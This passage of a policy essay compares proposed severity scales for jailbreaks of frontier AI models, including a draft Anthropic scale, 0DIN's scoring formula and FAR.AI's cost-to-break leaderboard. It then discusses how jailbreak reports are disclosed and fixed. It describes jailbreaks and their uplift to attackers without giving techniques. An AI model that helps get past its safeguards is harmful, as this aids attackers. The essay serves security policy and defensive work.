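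In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria are very close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic and its partners Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all Forum members, so the system is probably a successor to the CJS. Both are proposals, and no government appears to have adopted either.

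Other scales reflect other ideas of what matters. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT measures how well the technique transfers to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the output is.

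A jailbreak that works on every vendor's models and on every subject but produces mild output (BV, BM and RT of 1, FD of 0.2) scores 7.6. One that works on one in five vendors and one in ten models, on a narrow subject (RT of 0.2), but produces output as dangerous as possible scores about 4.3. This order is defensible for a bounty programme that wants to warn the whole industry. On the CJS scale, the first jailbreak might well be a CJS-0. The ratings can differ this much because the formula that gives it 7.6 has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak.

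The research organisation FAR.AI rates models instead of jailbreaks, by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of four models under identical conditions. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two results show only that the models withstood this particular effort, since UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch.

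FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses. No company could call this standard impossible to meet, which gives it a considerable advantage over what officials reportedly wanted in June. But it can't require any defence that the whole industry has neglected.

### Objections to the CJS scale

Anthropic wrote the draft weeks after a dispute in which it had good reason to want a scale with a "minor" category. The stop rule is based on the position Anthropic took in June, that a jailbreak without uplift doesn't matter much. Companies also do much of the testing that determines whether a jailbreak provides any uplift.

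The floor rule offers some protection because nobody can lower a computed level afterwards, but a company can still score the axes too leniently. Independent maintenance and scoring, as with CVSS, seem a better remedy. That scale also began with people from industry, in a working group for a US government advisory council, but an independent association of incident-response teams now maintains it, and others can publish their own scores for a company's flaws. If CAISI or UK AISI could score jailbreaks independently, it would matter less who drafted the severity scale. Anthropic's promise to tell officials about significant jailbreaks would help if they get enough detail to check the score.

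I think the moving baseline is the more serious problem. Suppose each new public model is 10% better at hacking than the best one before it, and a jailbreak of each gives attackers only that extra 10%. Every jailbreak looks minor compared with the previous model, but after ten releases attackers have about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) the ability they started with.

Measuring what a jailbreak adds to current tools makes sense when a company is deciding how to respond to that jailbreak. If an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's model, blocking it in Fable 5 protects nobody and inconveniences defenders. But this is a poor way to judge whether the industry as a whole is becoming more dangerous, because each company can say that its rivals' models already provide the same help.

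The FRONTIER Act instead excludes information only if people can get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". "Foundation model" is the bill's term for general-purpose AI. Under that rule, Anthropic couldn't have excused Fable 5's answers by showing that Kimi K2.7 gave them too, but it could still have pointed out that the flaws were publicly known. The drawback is that a company might have to block help that anyone can get from a free Chinese model. With little extra work, a scorer could report both the gain over all current tools and the gain over tools available on a fixed date or tools without AI.

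It is also unclear whether the baseline includes what jailbroken rival models can do. If it does, two models that can be jailbroken for under $300 would lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in all other models.

A severity scale doesn't make expert review faster, because to score capability gain, someone still has to give the same tasks to weaker models and judge the results. Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's report over about two weeks, but Anthropic says it had 90 minutes on 12 June.

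Scorers can still use the scale to decide what to find out first. A scorer who knows that a zero on capability gain ends the process will test the weaker models first, which might take only hours if the prompts are available. For the first night, a company and a regulator could agree to assume the worst plausible level and revise it as results come in. The floor rule would need rewording to allow this, because people who can't lower a level once they have computed it have an incentive to start low.

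### Reporting jailbreaks, and how fast companies respond

A severity score is useful only if somebody reports the jailbreak. Software companies have developed a routine for reporting flaws over decades. A researcher tells the maker privately, the maker gets a set period, often 90 days, to repair the flaw, and then the researcher publishes the details. The routine relies on the maker repairing the flaw, which makes the details much less dangerous.

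In a joint article in September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and the NCSC considered how far this carries over to AI. They thought that programmes for reporting ways around safeguards could help keep models secure after release and encourage responsible disclosure. They advised companies to define the scope clearly so that researchers know what counts, to find and fix known weaknesses internally before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work, and that a company needs sound basic security first.

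Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, follows some of this. The company has published which hacking tasks its classifiers should block, and it has ruled out some tricks, such as getting Claude to reveal its standing instructions, which Anthropic publishes anyway. Anthropic also promised, in its account of the return of Fable 5, that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It gave no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

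The June case gives some idea of how long a fix takes. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order, and it had a strong incentive to hurry because two of its most important products were offline. That is quick compared with 90 days, but slow if criminals already have the technique. A company can respond sooner with cruder measures, such as widening the safety margin or suspending accounts, and replace them later with something more precise.

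The volume of reports may become a bigger problem than the speed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites a study by one of its authors, who combined simple, publicly available techniques and found dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. A company can't sensibly treat a hundred such findings as separate faults, so it has to look for what they have in common and retrain against that.

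On the CJS scale, a jailbreak scores zero on discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is online. This reflects the danger accurately, since fewer people can use a secret technique. But a company that follows the scale may give a confidential report a lower priority than it would have given a post on social media about the same jailbreak. It could avoid this by setting its deadlines according to the score the jailbreak would have if it leaked.

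A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and a report to one vendor doesn't warn the rest. The executive order set up a national clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part, but the order doesn't extend the clearinghouse to jailbreaks. In June, Amazon's researchers and chief executive had no agreed scale for rating how serious their finding was.
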